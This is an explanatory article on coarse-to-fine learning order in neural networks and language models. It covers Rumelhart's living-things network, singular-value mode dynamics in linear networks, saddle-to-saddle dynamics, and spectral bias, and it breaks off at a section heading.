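# Coarse-to-fine learning order in modern deep networks and language models

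## The question and three meanings of "coarse"

Coarse-to-fine learning is the tendency of a neural network to learn broad or simple distinctions early in training and narrow or complicated ones later. Psychologists studied it in small networks during the 1980s and 1990s because children seem to form concepts in a similar order, from general to specific, though researchers still dispute how general a child's first distinctions are. Today's image classifiers and language models are millions of times larger, and it is not obvious that they learn in the same order.

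The best-known early example is a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart devised around 1990 to store facts about eight living things: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Its input is an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and the correct output is every valid completion, here grow, move, fly and sing. A layer of eight units sits between input and output, and each item produces its own pattern of activity there. James McClelland, Timothy Rogers and their colleagues repeated the training, recorded these patterns at intervals and measured the straight-line distances between them. At first all eight items had nearly the same pattern. Then the plants moved away from the animals, while oak and rose still lay close together. Next the birds separated from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and robin separated from canary last. This order held across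 sets of runs that began from different random settings, though the timing varied a good deal. In one set, a snapshot after 100 sweeps through the facts showed only the plant–animal split, and one after 150 also showed the intermediate groups. In another, the corresponding snapshots came at 200 and 500 sweeps.

The network got the canary's wings right well before its colour, even though three of the eight items are yellow and only two have wings, so frequency alone does not explain the order. Wings occur together with feathers and flight in both birds, so what the network learned about the robin also applied to the canary. The yellow items (a canary, a daisy and a sunfish) have little else in common. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) later derived the same order for a simplified network. Broad distinctions account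 for more of the link between items and properties, and the network learns stronger patterns faster.

That derivation is a reason to expect the same order elsewhere, but it assumes small random starting values, slow learning and data with a tree-like structure. Saxe and colleagues found that a network without the middle layer learns all the distinctions at nearly the same time. When they changed the similarities among the items so that the middle or lowest level of the tree held the sharpest contrasts, that level gained the advantage in learning. Photographs and ordinary text may not be structured like Rumelhart's eight items, whose properties people had largely coded by hand. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* addresses the reliance on hand-coding by using modern networks and raw pixels, and reports recovering several of the earlier results.

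### Some vocabulary

A neural network turns an input, written as numbers, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts some of the numbers in this chain, called *weights*. A *loss* measures how far the output is from the desired one, for instance by adding up the squared differences. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeatedly calculating which direction to change each weight, then shifting all the weights slightly in those directions. Each shift is called a *training step* and is usually based on a batch of examples. The weights start as random numbers, so the output is nearly meaningless at first, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

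A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point during training. To find out what a network had learned by step 10,000, researchers can load the checkpoint from that step and test it. They often examine the network's *representation* of an input, which is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, as well as the output. In Rumelhart's network, the representation of each item was the row of eight numbers.

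An *image classifier* takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as "bus" or "robin". A *language model* works on *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which software splits a text. Its basic training task is *next-token prediction*, which means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Nobody labels words as verbs or animals for it, so any categories it forms must come from that task.

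### What "learned before" means

A learning order is the sequence in which a network meets a stated criterion for different distinctions, statistics or skills during training. Write $m_A(t)$ for some measurement of A at training step $t$, and $\theta_A$ for the value that counts as having learned it. The step at which the network learns A is then

$$t_A = \min\{\,t : m_A(t) \ge \theta_A\,\}$$

and the network learns A before B if $t_A < t_B$. A coarse-to-fine order is one in which the broader or simpler item comes first. The definition leaves open which measurement and which threshold to use, and this choice can settle the answer before anyone trains anything.

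Rogers and McClelland found this in a larger version of the network, which covered 21 plants and animals. The distances between its representations showed that it separated plants from animals first, as before. But it learned to produce the middle-level names, such as "bird" and "tree", before both the general names, such as "animal" and "plant", and the specific ones, such as "robin" and "oak". The experimenters had made the middle-level names more frequent in training because parents use them more often when talking to children. The same network therefore had two valid learning orders, one for its representations and one for the names it produced.

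Thresholds need at least as much care. Suppose a researcher counts a distinction as learned once accuracy reaches 60 percent. A classifier that correctly labels a picture "robin" has also placed it among the birds. If the researcher reads the broad answer off the narrow one, broad accuracy is at least as high as narrow accuracy at every step, so no network can reach the threshold on the narrow distinction first. Guessing adds to the bias, since it yields 50 percent accuracy on two equally common groups and 1 percent on a hundred equally common classes. A fairer comparison would measure each accuracy curve against its own chance and final levels.

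Curves can also move in the wrong direction for a while. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, the output for "a salmon can fly" starts near zero, rises as the network learns to distinguish animals from plants, and falls again once it separates birds from fish. The untrained network is right about this fact by accident, then wrong, then right for good. The point at which the network first passes the threshold would therefore be misleading, and a better criterion would require it to stay above the threshold.

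The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely the learning order can be measured. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained for 150,000 steps on an invented grammar, whose words fall into large groups that split into four middle-sized groups and then eight small ones. Checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps, 150 in all. At step 69,000 the middle-sized groups were in place but the small ones were not, and by step 134,000 all the small ones were too. An error of 1,000 steps hardly matters for a gap that large. The criterion for when a group is in place is less precise, because the paper tracks how word vectors cluster in a two-dimensional projection, and the apparent clusters depend a good deal on how the projection flattens the vectors.

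Measuring shorter gaps requires more frequent checkpoints. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared a language model's predictions after verbs of different classes, including verbs that take a recipient (such as "give") and verbs of motion, which take a destination. Predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before predictions for individual verbs within a class did. A much simpler model, built from counts of which words occur together in the same text, showed the opposite order, so the text alone does not determine the order. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) objects that a model that stores only individual cases, without abstract classes, can also produce the class-first pattern. If so, the measured order is still correct, but it is weak evidence that the model has formed an abstract class.

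### Three senses of "coarse"

The meaning closest to Rumelhart's network is learning *broad categories before narrow ones*. A new birdwatcher can tell ducks from gulls long before telling a mallard from a gadwall. A broad category is a superclass, which is a group of related classes, such as "vehicle" for car, bus and train. Someone or something has to define the grouping, and a zoologist, a dictionary and a clustering program may give different ones.

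*Low-order statistics before high-order ones* is the claim that a network learns patterns involving few parts of the input before patterns involving many. It need not involve categories. The average brightness of each pixel across a set of pictures is a first-order statistic. The covariance of two pixels, which measures how far they brighten and darken together, is second-order, and patterns that involve three or more pixels jointly are of higher order. Similarly, someone who looks at a page of Polish without knowing the language will soon notice the many z's, then that z tends to follow s and c, and only much later the longer endings.

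*Simple functions before complex ones* concerns the rule that maps input to output. For example, a smooth yearly wave captures most of how a city's temperature depends on the date, but cold snaps and warm weeks require a much more complex curve. A network that fits the wave before the cold snaps has learned the simpler function first. "Simple" has several definitions, such as slow variation or a straight dividing line, so anyone making a claim in this sense has to specify which one they mean.

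These often go together, but they are distinct, as an example with three light switches shows. Each switch is up or down, which makes eight settings, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. "On" and "off" are the broadest categories, with four settings each. No single switch provides any information about the lamp, because each is up in half of the "on" settings and half of the "off" settings. Pairs of switches provide none either, since every combination of two positions occurs equally often in both categories. The lamp's state can be determined only from all three switches together, so the distinction is third-order, and no weighted sum of the switches compared with a threshold can express it.

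The "on" settings include a narrow category, the single setting with all three switches up. Counting the raised switches and checking for three is a very simple rule that identifies it. The averages also distinguish it, because each switch is always up in this category and up less than half the time outside it. If broad categories are learned first, a network should learn whether the lamp is on before it learns the narrow category, but if low-order statistics or simple functions are learned first, the order should be reversed. Mushrooms pose much the same problem. No simple visual feature separates edible from poisonous ones, but the fly agaric, a single poisonous species, is easy to spot by its red cap and white flecks.

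The living-things result applies to only one of these senses. In the simplified network of Saxe and colleagues, every item has its own input, so a weighted sum can single out "canary" as easily as "animal", and both distinctions are in the same second-order table of items against properties. The broad and narrow distinctions differ in how much of the table each accounts for, but not in the order of the statistics or the form of the function. Claims about low-order statistics and simple functions therefore need separate evidence.

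### Curricula, easy examples and layers

A *curriculum* is an order that the trainer imposes. In *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning*, Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues (2021) built one for classifiers by using software to arrange similar classes into a tree. In their illustration with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the first stage has two labels, vehicles and animals, the second has four, and the last has the original ten. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary training, especially when there are many labels. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested a similar curriculum on a different task, going from pairs of opposites up to 36 classes, and found no improvement over training on all 36 from the start. Both results are about whether an imposed order helps, and neither shows what order a network learns in without one. Rumelhart's network learned the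 broad distinctions first even though it received every fact in every sweep.

*Easy examples before hard ones* is an order among inputs. A network may correctly label a sharp photograph of a canary as both "bird" and "canary" early in training, but get both labels wrong for a blurred one until late in training. Stretcu and colleagues make the same distinction for curricula, which can order either the examples (short sentences before long ones, for a translation system) or the labels. An experiment can confuse the two orders if the pictures that test a broad distinction are clearer than those that test a narrow one. Testing both distinctions on the same pictures removes that problem.

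Learning order can also be confused with the *order of the layers* in a trained network. In many image classifiers, the early layers respond to edges and textures and the later ones to whole objects. An input goes through all the layers in a single pass, with the weights fixed, whereas a learning order develops over many passes as the weights change. For example, the last layer of a classifier might separate animals from vehicles at step 1,000 and one breed of dog from another only at step 50,000, with the progression from edges to objects present at both checkpoints.

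## Why strong patterns are learned first: modes and singular values

Rumelhart's network is tiny by modern standards, but its training is hard to analyse exactly because every unit passes its input through a curved function. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, removed the curved functions and kept only the weighted sums. The resulting *linear* network can compute only what a single table of weights could, so it is a poor choice for hard problems. But it still alternates between slow and rapid learning, as many ordinary networks do, and it is simple enough for a formula to give the timing of these changes.

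### One equation for each pattern

The weight matrix $W_1$ connects the input to a hidden layer, and $W_2$ connects the hidden layer to the output. Each input $x$ represents one item, with a 1 in that item's position and 0s everywhere else. The network predicts the item's properties as $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between $\hat y$ and the true properties $y$.

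If the learning rate $\lambda$, which sets the size of each shift in the weights, is small, the weights barely move during one sweep through the items. Only the total over the sweep matters then, and for this network the data enter that total through a single table, the *input-output correlation matrix* $\Sigma_{yx}$. It has a row for each property and a column for each item. The weights follow

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\right)W_1^{T}$$

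where $t$ counts sweeps and $\tau = 1/\lambda$. The bracket is the part of the table that the network has yet to learn. Both equations multiply this error by the weights of the *other* layer, so if both layers start near zero, both change slowly at first, however large the error is.

*Singular value decomposition* rewrites the table as a sum of modes:

$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}$$

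Each mode links a pattern over the items, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern over the properties, $u_\alpha$, with a strength given by the singular value $s_\alpha$. The item patterns are mutually orthogonal, as are the property patterns, so each mode can grow without disturbing the rest if the weights start out aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for this aligned start, and their simulations from small random weights gave similar curves.

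Take one mode with singular value $s$, and let $c$ and $d$ be its strength in the first and second layers. The matrix equations reduce to

$$\tau \frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau \frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

The difference $c^2 - d^2$ never changes, so if both layers start near zero, they are roughly equal by the time the mode is strong. Setting $c = d$ and writing $a = cd$ for the strength of the mode in the whole network gives

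$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

Simple models of an epidemic in a closed population use the same equation. Growth is slow while $a$ is small, because there is little to build on, and slow again near the end, because little error remains. Early on, $a$ grows like money at compound interest, at a rate of $2s/\tau$. The full solution from a starting strength $a_0$ is an S-shaped curve,

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

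and the time it takes to climb from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of $s$ is

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

Since the logarithm changes slowly, a mode that is twice as strong takes only a little over half as long.

A network with one table of weights and no hidden layer learns every mode at the same relative rate, whatever its singular value. Each mode follows $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$, which has the solution $b(t) = s\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$ when $b$ starts at zero. A strong mode grows faster but has further to grow, and the two effects cancel, so every mode is 63 percent complete at time $\tau$. Strong modes get ahead only when growth compounds, which requires two layers that amplify each other.

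Strong modes keep their advantage in networks with more layers. For $L$ tables of weights with equal starting strengths, the equation becomes $\tau\, da/dt = L\,a^{2-2/L}(s-a)$, which reproduces the earlier cases for $L = 1$ and $L = 2$. With three or more tables, the time a mode spends near zero is still inversely proportional to $s$.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Saxe and colleagues illustrated the theory with four items and seven properties, few enough to work out by hand. (They also multiplied the whole table by a constant, which changes the speed of learning but not the order.)

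| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values come from counting the properties that each pair of items shares. An item shares three with itself, two with its fellow animal or plant, and one (grow) with each of the other two items. A pattern that treats all four items alike adds these counts, giving 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. A pattern that separates animals from plants subtracts the counts between the two groups, giving 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. A pattern that separates canary from salmon and ignores the plants gives 3 − 2 = 1, as does one that separates oak from rose and ignores the animals. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers. The last column below shows the learning times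 that the formula gives with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | + | + | + | + | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ |
| Canary or salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.6τ |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 4.6τ |

With a learning rate of 0.01, $\tau$ is 100 sweeps, so the network finishes learning these modes after about 210, 300 and 460 sweeps. The learning periods overlap a good deal. After 150 sweeps (1.5τ), the "living thing" mode is 91 percent complete, "animal or plant" is 51 percent complete and the two species modes are 17 percent complete.

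With only the "living thing" mode in place, the network gives every item each property's average over the whole table: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving, 0.25 for flying. The "animal or plant" mode replaces these with the averages for each kingdom. Animals now score 1 for moving, 0 for roots, and 0.5 for flying, because one of the two animals flies. The species modes then supply the individual facts. This explains the temporary error about flying salmon. If the modes came in one at a time, the salmon's score for flying would go from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5 and back to 0.

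The hidden layer goes through the same sequence. In the solution, item $i$'s coordinate along mode $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v_{\alpha i}$, so two items move apart only as the modes that distinguish them grow. At first, the canary is equally far from the salmon and the oak. At 1.5τ it is about 1.8 times as far from the oak as from the salmon, but by the end of training only about 1.2 times. The split between kingdoms is therefore most visible partway through training, and anyone who examined only the finished network would underestimate it.

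In the one-layer network, all four modes reach half strength at 0.69τ. If the criterion is instead to come within $\epsilon = 0.01$ of the final value $s$, the time is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, and the "living thing" mode finishes last, at 5.6τ against 4.6τ for the species. This order comes only from the choice of criterion, because 0.01 is a smaller share of 2.65 than of 1.

### Does breadth make a pattern strong?

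Nothing in the equations refers to categories, only to singular values. Getting from there to "broad categories first" takes an argument with three premises:

1. A broad distinction involves more items, and more of their properties, than a narrow one.
2. A pattern that more items and properties share has a larger singular value.
3. A network learns patterns with larger singular values sooner.

The link between sharing and singular values is the most secure of these. Suppose a group of $K_o$ items all have the same $K_f$ properties, and nothing else in the table overlaps with them. This block of ones has a singular value of exactly $\sqrt{K_oK_f}$. Something similar holds with noise. Saxe and colleagues considered a category inside a large random table of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties, where a property occurs with probability $p$ within the category and $q$ outside it. A linear network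 can recover the category, at least in part, if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1$$

In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, 40 items with 40 properties in common are enough when the first fraction equals 1.

But a block's strength depends on the product $K_oK_f$, and breadth concerns only $K_o$. Eighty items that share five properties make as strong a block as twenty items that share twenty. So it matters a lot whether broad distinctions also involve more properties, which depends on the data. This seems likely for plants and animals, but much less likely for male and female, a distinction that applies to most animals but affects few of the facts in a children's encyclopedia. Superclasses from a dictionary probably vary in how much their members share. For example, a submarine and a bicycle are both vehicles, but their photographs have little in common.

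For a balanced tree there is a precise condition. Let $M_k$ be the number of groups at level $k$ of the tree, and let $q_k$ be the number of properties shared by two items whose smallest common group is at that level. For $P$ items, the squared singular value of a distinction at level $l$ is

$$s_l^2 = P\sum_{k \ge l}\frac{q_k - q_{k-1}}{M_k}$$

with $q_{-1} = 0$. In the four-item example, $q$ is 1, 2 and 3 for living things, kingdoms and species, and $M$ is 1, 2 and 4, which gives 7, 3 and 1 again. Going down one level removes one term from the sum. So the broader distinction is stronger whenever that term is positive, that is, whenever items from the same group have more in common than items from different groups.

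Saxe and colleagues showed that, given enough properties, this always holds for data generated by a simple simulation of evolution. Each property starts at the root of the tree as +1 or −1 with equal probability and has a small chance of flipping along each branch, so close relatives share the same value more often than distant ones. If similarity rises by the same amount at every level and each group splits into four, the learning time roughly doubles from one level to the next.

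Adding four properties to the four-item table reverses the coarse-to-fine order. Two apply only to animals, with +1 for warm-blooded and −1 for cold-blooded, and +1 for laying eggs on land and −1 for laying them in water. The other two apply only to plants, with +1 for pollination by wind and −1 for pollination by insects, and +1 for smooth stems and −1 for thorny ones. The two animals take opposite values on their properties, as do the two plants on theirs, and the entry is 0 where a property does not apply. The canary and the salmon now agree on two properties and disagree on two, for a net similarity of 0, while the canary and the oak still have a similarity of 1. The singular value of "animal or plant" remains √3, but those of the species modes rise from 1 to √5. The network finishes separating canary from salmon and oak from rose at 2.4τ, and animals from plants only at 3.0τ.

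The same facts produce the usual order if the one property with the values +1 and −1 is replaced by two that are either present or absent, such as "warm-blooded" and "cold-blooded". The singular values are then 3 for "living thing", √5 for "animal or plant" and √3 for the species, so the broad distinction is again learned before the species. Every property that sets the canary apart from the salmon now also sets it apart from the plants, and therefore strengthens both modes. Whether the broad distinction comes first can thus depend on how the facts are encoded as numbers.

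Modes need not correspond to categories. If items form a ring in which neighbours are similar, like the months of the year, the modes are waves around the ring. Saxe and colleagues found that the slowest waves have the largest singular values, so they are learned first. This resembles spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying functions first.

### Conditions for strong modes to come first

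A network provably learns the strongest modes first, but only under certain conditions, including that its weights start small. Suppose a species mode in the original example begins at strength 0.05 and "animal or plant" at 0.01. Both reach half strength at about 1.5τ, because the species mode's fivefold head start cancels the broader mode's advantage. If both starting strengths are 10,000 times smaller, the same head start makes little difference, and "animal or plant" reaches half strength at 4.1τ, before the species mode at 6.1τ. A network that has already learned a good deal may also learn in a different order, for example when an existing model is trained further on new data.

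The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent with steps small enough that the fastest mode takes many sweeps to grow. In the four-item example, this means a learning rate well below $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$. Other optimisers scale the steps differently and can weaken the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how the choice of optimiser affects simplicity bias.

Finally, the inputs must be uncorrelated. Rumelhart's items meet this condition because each has its own input unit, but photographs don't because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. When inputs are correlated, the bracket in the learning equations becomes $\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_x$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the input correlation matrix, and the singular values of $\Sigma_{yx}$ no longer determine the learning order on their own. Leaving aside the fact that real classifiers are not linear, this is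 probably the biggest obstacle to applying the formula directly to an image classifier.

### Plateaus, saddles and nonlinear networks

The sum of squared errors in the four-item example starts at about 12, the number of ones in the table. It falls to 5 once the network learns the "living thing" mode, to 2 after "animal or plant" and to 0 after the species. If the starting weights are tiny, the error stays near 12, 5 and 2 for a while before each drop. On these plateaus the network is near a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. One saddle is where all the weights are zero, and another is where the network contains only the "living thing" mode. In a linear network, every point where gradient descent could stall is a saddle, except the best fit. Training therefore eventually leaves each plateau, and the strongest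 remaining mode grows fastest as it does.

This description uses saddles rather than singular values, which makes it easier to extend to nonlinear networks. In an early attempt by simulation, Saxe and colleagues generated 32 items with 1,000 properties each from a five-level tree and trained a network whose hidden units apply tanh, an S-shaped curve. The network's modes grew much as the linear theory predicted, though the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small initial weights starts out nearly linear, and there is less reason to expect the theory to hold later in training.

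Many modern networks use the *ReLU*, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because it has a corner at zero, it does not look like a single straight line however small the weights are. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how such networks leave the first saddle, where all weights are zero. It proves that along the fastest way out, the weight tables in the deeper layers are close to *rank one*, meaning a single mode dominates each table. The bound on the second singular value relative to the first shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the layer's position, so a layer has to be sixteen times as deep to halve it.

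They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. After the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second became prominent towards the end of training, as we would expect if modes grew one at a time. However, these are singular values of the weights, whereas the linear theory ties the order of learning to singular values of the data. Low rank shows that the network computes something simple early on, but not that it has learned a broad category.

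The first step is not always as simple as possible, either. Bantzis and colleagues give a counterexample with eight points evenly spaced around a circle and alternating labels. For a three-layer ReLU network, the fastest escape from the first saddle using only rank-one weight matrices has a speed of 0.41, but an escape with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster escape. They prove results only for this first escape, and conjecture that training passes through a sequence of saddles with gradually rising rank.

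*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) takes a more general approach. If a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit, adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. The small network's best fit is therefore a stationary point of the larger network, and usually a saddle. Two units with identical weights also receive identical updates, so they stay identical and work like a single unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time, reach the narrow network's best fit, pause there, and then bring another unit into use. A unit here is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a small filter in a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition), or an attention head in a *transformer*, the design behind most language models.

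A solution is simple in this sense if it needs few units. In a linear network that means low rank, and in a ReLU network it means a function with few corners. But a simple solution need not capture a broad distinction. In the example of the lamp and the three switches, a single ReLU unit can detect the narrow category in which all three switches are up by adding the switches and subtracting two. The broad distinction between "on" and "off" takes more than one unit. A network that adds units one at a time could therefore learn the narrow category first.

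Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure a similar difficulty by a function's *leap*, roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must combine at once to make progress. They conjecture that training time grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and prove a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. The lamp has a leap of three, so if its switches were among 100, learning it would take on the order of 100 times as long as learning a function with a leap of one or two.

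Plateaus are also weaker evidence for the singular-value explanation than they appear, because Zhang and colleagues found two separate causes for them. In linear networks, the stages are apart in time because the modes of the data differ in strength. In a simplified form of attention, they are apart because the heads start with different weights and the largest grows disproportionately fast. In the illustrative equation $dv/dt = v^2$, a weight that starts at 0.02 diverges at time 50, when one that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.02.

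In experiments where all the modes had equal strength, the linear network learned everything in one step after its initial plateau, but the attention model still learned in stages. Adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus because it brought the largest starting weights closer together, while widening the linear network had little effect. So a staircase-shaped loss curve from a transformer does not by itself show that the data contain strong and weak patterns.

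Linear networks can learn in stages without small starting weights. A network that starts with large weights of low rank also does so, because it initially behaves much like a narrower network. With ordinary random weights, a larger scale makes the plateaus shorter and less distinct, but at intermediate scales the network still goes through roughly the same sequence of solutions. This suggests the theory may still apply to practical models, which rarely start from the tiny weights it assumes. Tanh networks, however, may not go through the later stages, because their weights become rank one early in training but nothing keeps them that way.

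Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddles exist in deep networks, but they analysed movement between them only in two-layer networks. Their deep examples are simulations, and the attention model they analysed lacks the *softmax*, which turns attention scores into proportions. A transformer also combines attention with ordinary layers and has connections that skip over both. It is still an open question which of these parts would take on new units as the solution becomes more complex.

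## Simple functions first: spectral bias and its relatives

A linear network can only draw straight boundaries, so the theory of modes doesn't rank straight boundaries against curved ones. Researchers who study nonlinear networks have often ranked functions by frequency instead. *Fourier analysis* rewrites a function as a sum of waves. Slow waves change gradually as the input changes, while fast ones rise and fall many times over the same range. *Spectral bias* is the tendency of a network to fit the slow waves in its target before the fast ones.

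### Experiments with waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. The waves ranged from 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, in steps of 5. The network trained on the same 200 evenly spaced points at each of 80,000 steps, and every 100 steps the researchers measured how much of each wave its output contained. On average over ten runs, the network learned the slower waves first. The order stayed the same when the researchers gave the faster waves larger amplitudes, from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, so amplitude alone does not determine the order.

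Nudging the weights in random directions after training degraded the fast waves in the output sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that a network can produce fast waves only with a precise combination of weights.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the bias indirectly on the MNIST digits, because the full set of waves over a 784-pixel image is far too large to compute. They labelled two kinds of digit 0 and 1, added a wave to the labels as noise, and measured the network's error against the true labels on other images. Slow noise did lasting harm. With fast noise, the error fell early and rose later, and stronger noise raised the lowest error only slightly. Apparently the network learned the digits before the noise. For a more direct measurement, they replaced the waves with similar functions, the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel. The network fitted the true labels by about step 200 and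 the fast noise only later.

*Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) independently reported the same order for targets in which slow waves dominate. In *Frequency Principle* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues then devised a test for ordinary image classifiers. They split each image's label into a slow part, which is a weighted average of the labels of similar images, and a fast part, which is the remainder. During training, they tracked the error in each part relative to that part's size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error in the slow part fell faster at every averaging width they tried, including in VGG16, a large convolutional network. But slow waves also dominate the labels in both datasets, so these results can't show whether the networks learned the slow part first because it was slow or because it was strong. The sum of sines is better evidence because it separates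 the effect of slowness from that of strength.

Not every gradual method fits low frequencies first. The Jacobi method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated correction, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues ran it and a neural network on the same equation and found that the two removed errors in opposite orders.

### Why wide networks fit slow waves first

Gradient descent cannot correct a network's output for one input alone, because the weights that it changes also affect the output for others. The *neural tangent kernel* $K(x,x')$ measures this side effect: how far the output at $x$ moves when training corrects the output at $x'$. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, $K$ hardly changes during training. If $r$ is the list of errors on the training inputs and $\eta$ is the learning rate, gradient descent on the squared error gives

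$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta K r$$

An *eigenfunction* of $K$ is a pattern of errors that $K$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its *eigenvalue*. The amount $c_i$ of each such pattern in the error shrinks independently of the rest:

$$c_i(t) = c_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues because $K$ is usually larger for similar inputs. If the outputs for neighbouring inputs are all too low, correcting one helps correct the others. If they alternate between too low and too high, the corrections mostly cancel.

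*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites a result for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, in which learning speed falls with the square of the frequency. Suppose a target contains a low-frequency wave with $\lambda = 1$ and a wave of five times the frequency with $\lambda = 1/25 = 0.04$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the network learns them as follows.

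| Step | Slow wave learned | Fast wave learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 3% |
| 30 | 95% | 11% |
| 173 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 750 | nearly 100% | 95% |

These percentages do not depend on the amplitudes, so the fast wave would be learned just as late if it were ten times as tall. This fits the experiment with sines.

The same equation describes the network with no hidden layer, which learned all its modes at the same relative rate. The items in that example shared no input units, so correcting one had no effect on the others and all the eigenvalues were equal. When inputs overlap, the eigenvalues differ, and the network learns some modes faster than others even without a second layer to amplify the strong patterns. Under a fixed kernel, an error shrinks fastest at the start, whereas a mode that grows from tiny weights has an early plateau. If a loss curve flattens and later drops steeply,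 the kernel has probably changed.

Proofs exist only for restricted cases. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) credits the first proofs to Basri and colleagues and to Bietti and Mairal, who assumed two-layer networks and evenly distributed inputs. Later work allowed unevenly distributed inputs. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, still describes the kernel explanation as applying in certain situations. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), smooth activation functions such as tanh produce a stronger spectral bias than ReLU, whose corners make abrupt changes easier to represent.

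Even under a fixed kernel, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues need not be slow waves. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) studied fully connected networks of infinite width and depth whose random starting weights have a critical spread. They proved that the kernel of such a network is proportional to the correlation between its outputs for different inputs. The network therefore first fits the main patterns of similarity in its data, whatever these look like. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) describes a related result for deep, wide linear networks, where the covariance of the inputs sets the learning speeds. This partly fills the gap that correlated pixels left in the theory of modes.

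### Frequency within an image

Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of frequency that people often confuse. *Image frequency* is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next, which is low in a clear sky and high at a sharp edge. Spectral bias concerns *response frequency*, which is how fast a network's output changes as the pixel values change.

A detector that adds up an image's pixels with alternating signs, as on a chessboard, responds to the finest detail the image can hold. Its response frequency is still very low, because its output changes steadily as any pixel gets brighter. A rule that divides average brightness into a hundred narrow steps and outputs 1 for the odd steps and 0 for the even ones ignores all detail, but its response frequency is high, because its output flips back and forth as the image brightens. A network should learn the chessboard detector first if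 all else is equal, which it rarely is. Photographs vary much less in their finest detail than in their broad areas of light and dark, and this would slow the learning of the detector.

The two frequencies do coincide when a network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its brightness, because the image is then the function the network learns. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* also mentions image generators that settle a picture's layout before its details. That order arises while a trained network produces one picture, so it is not the order in which the network learns.

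### Straight boundaries before curved ones

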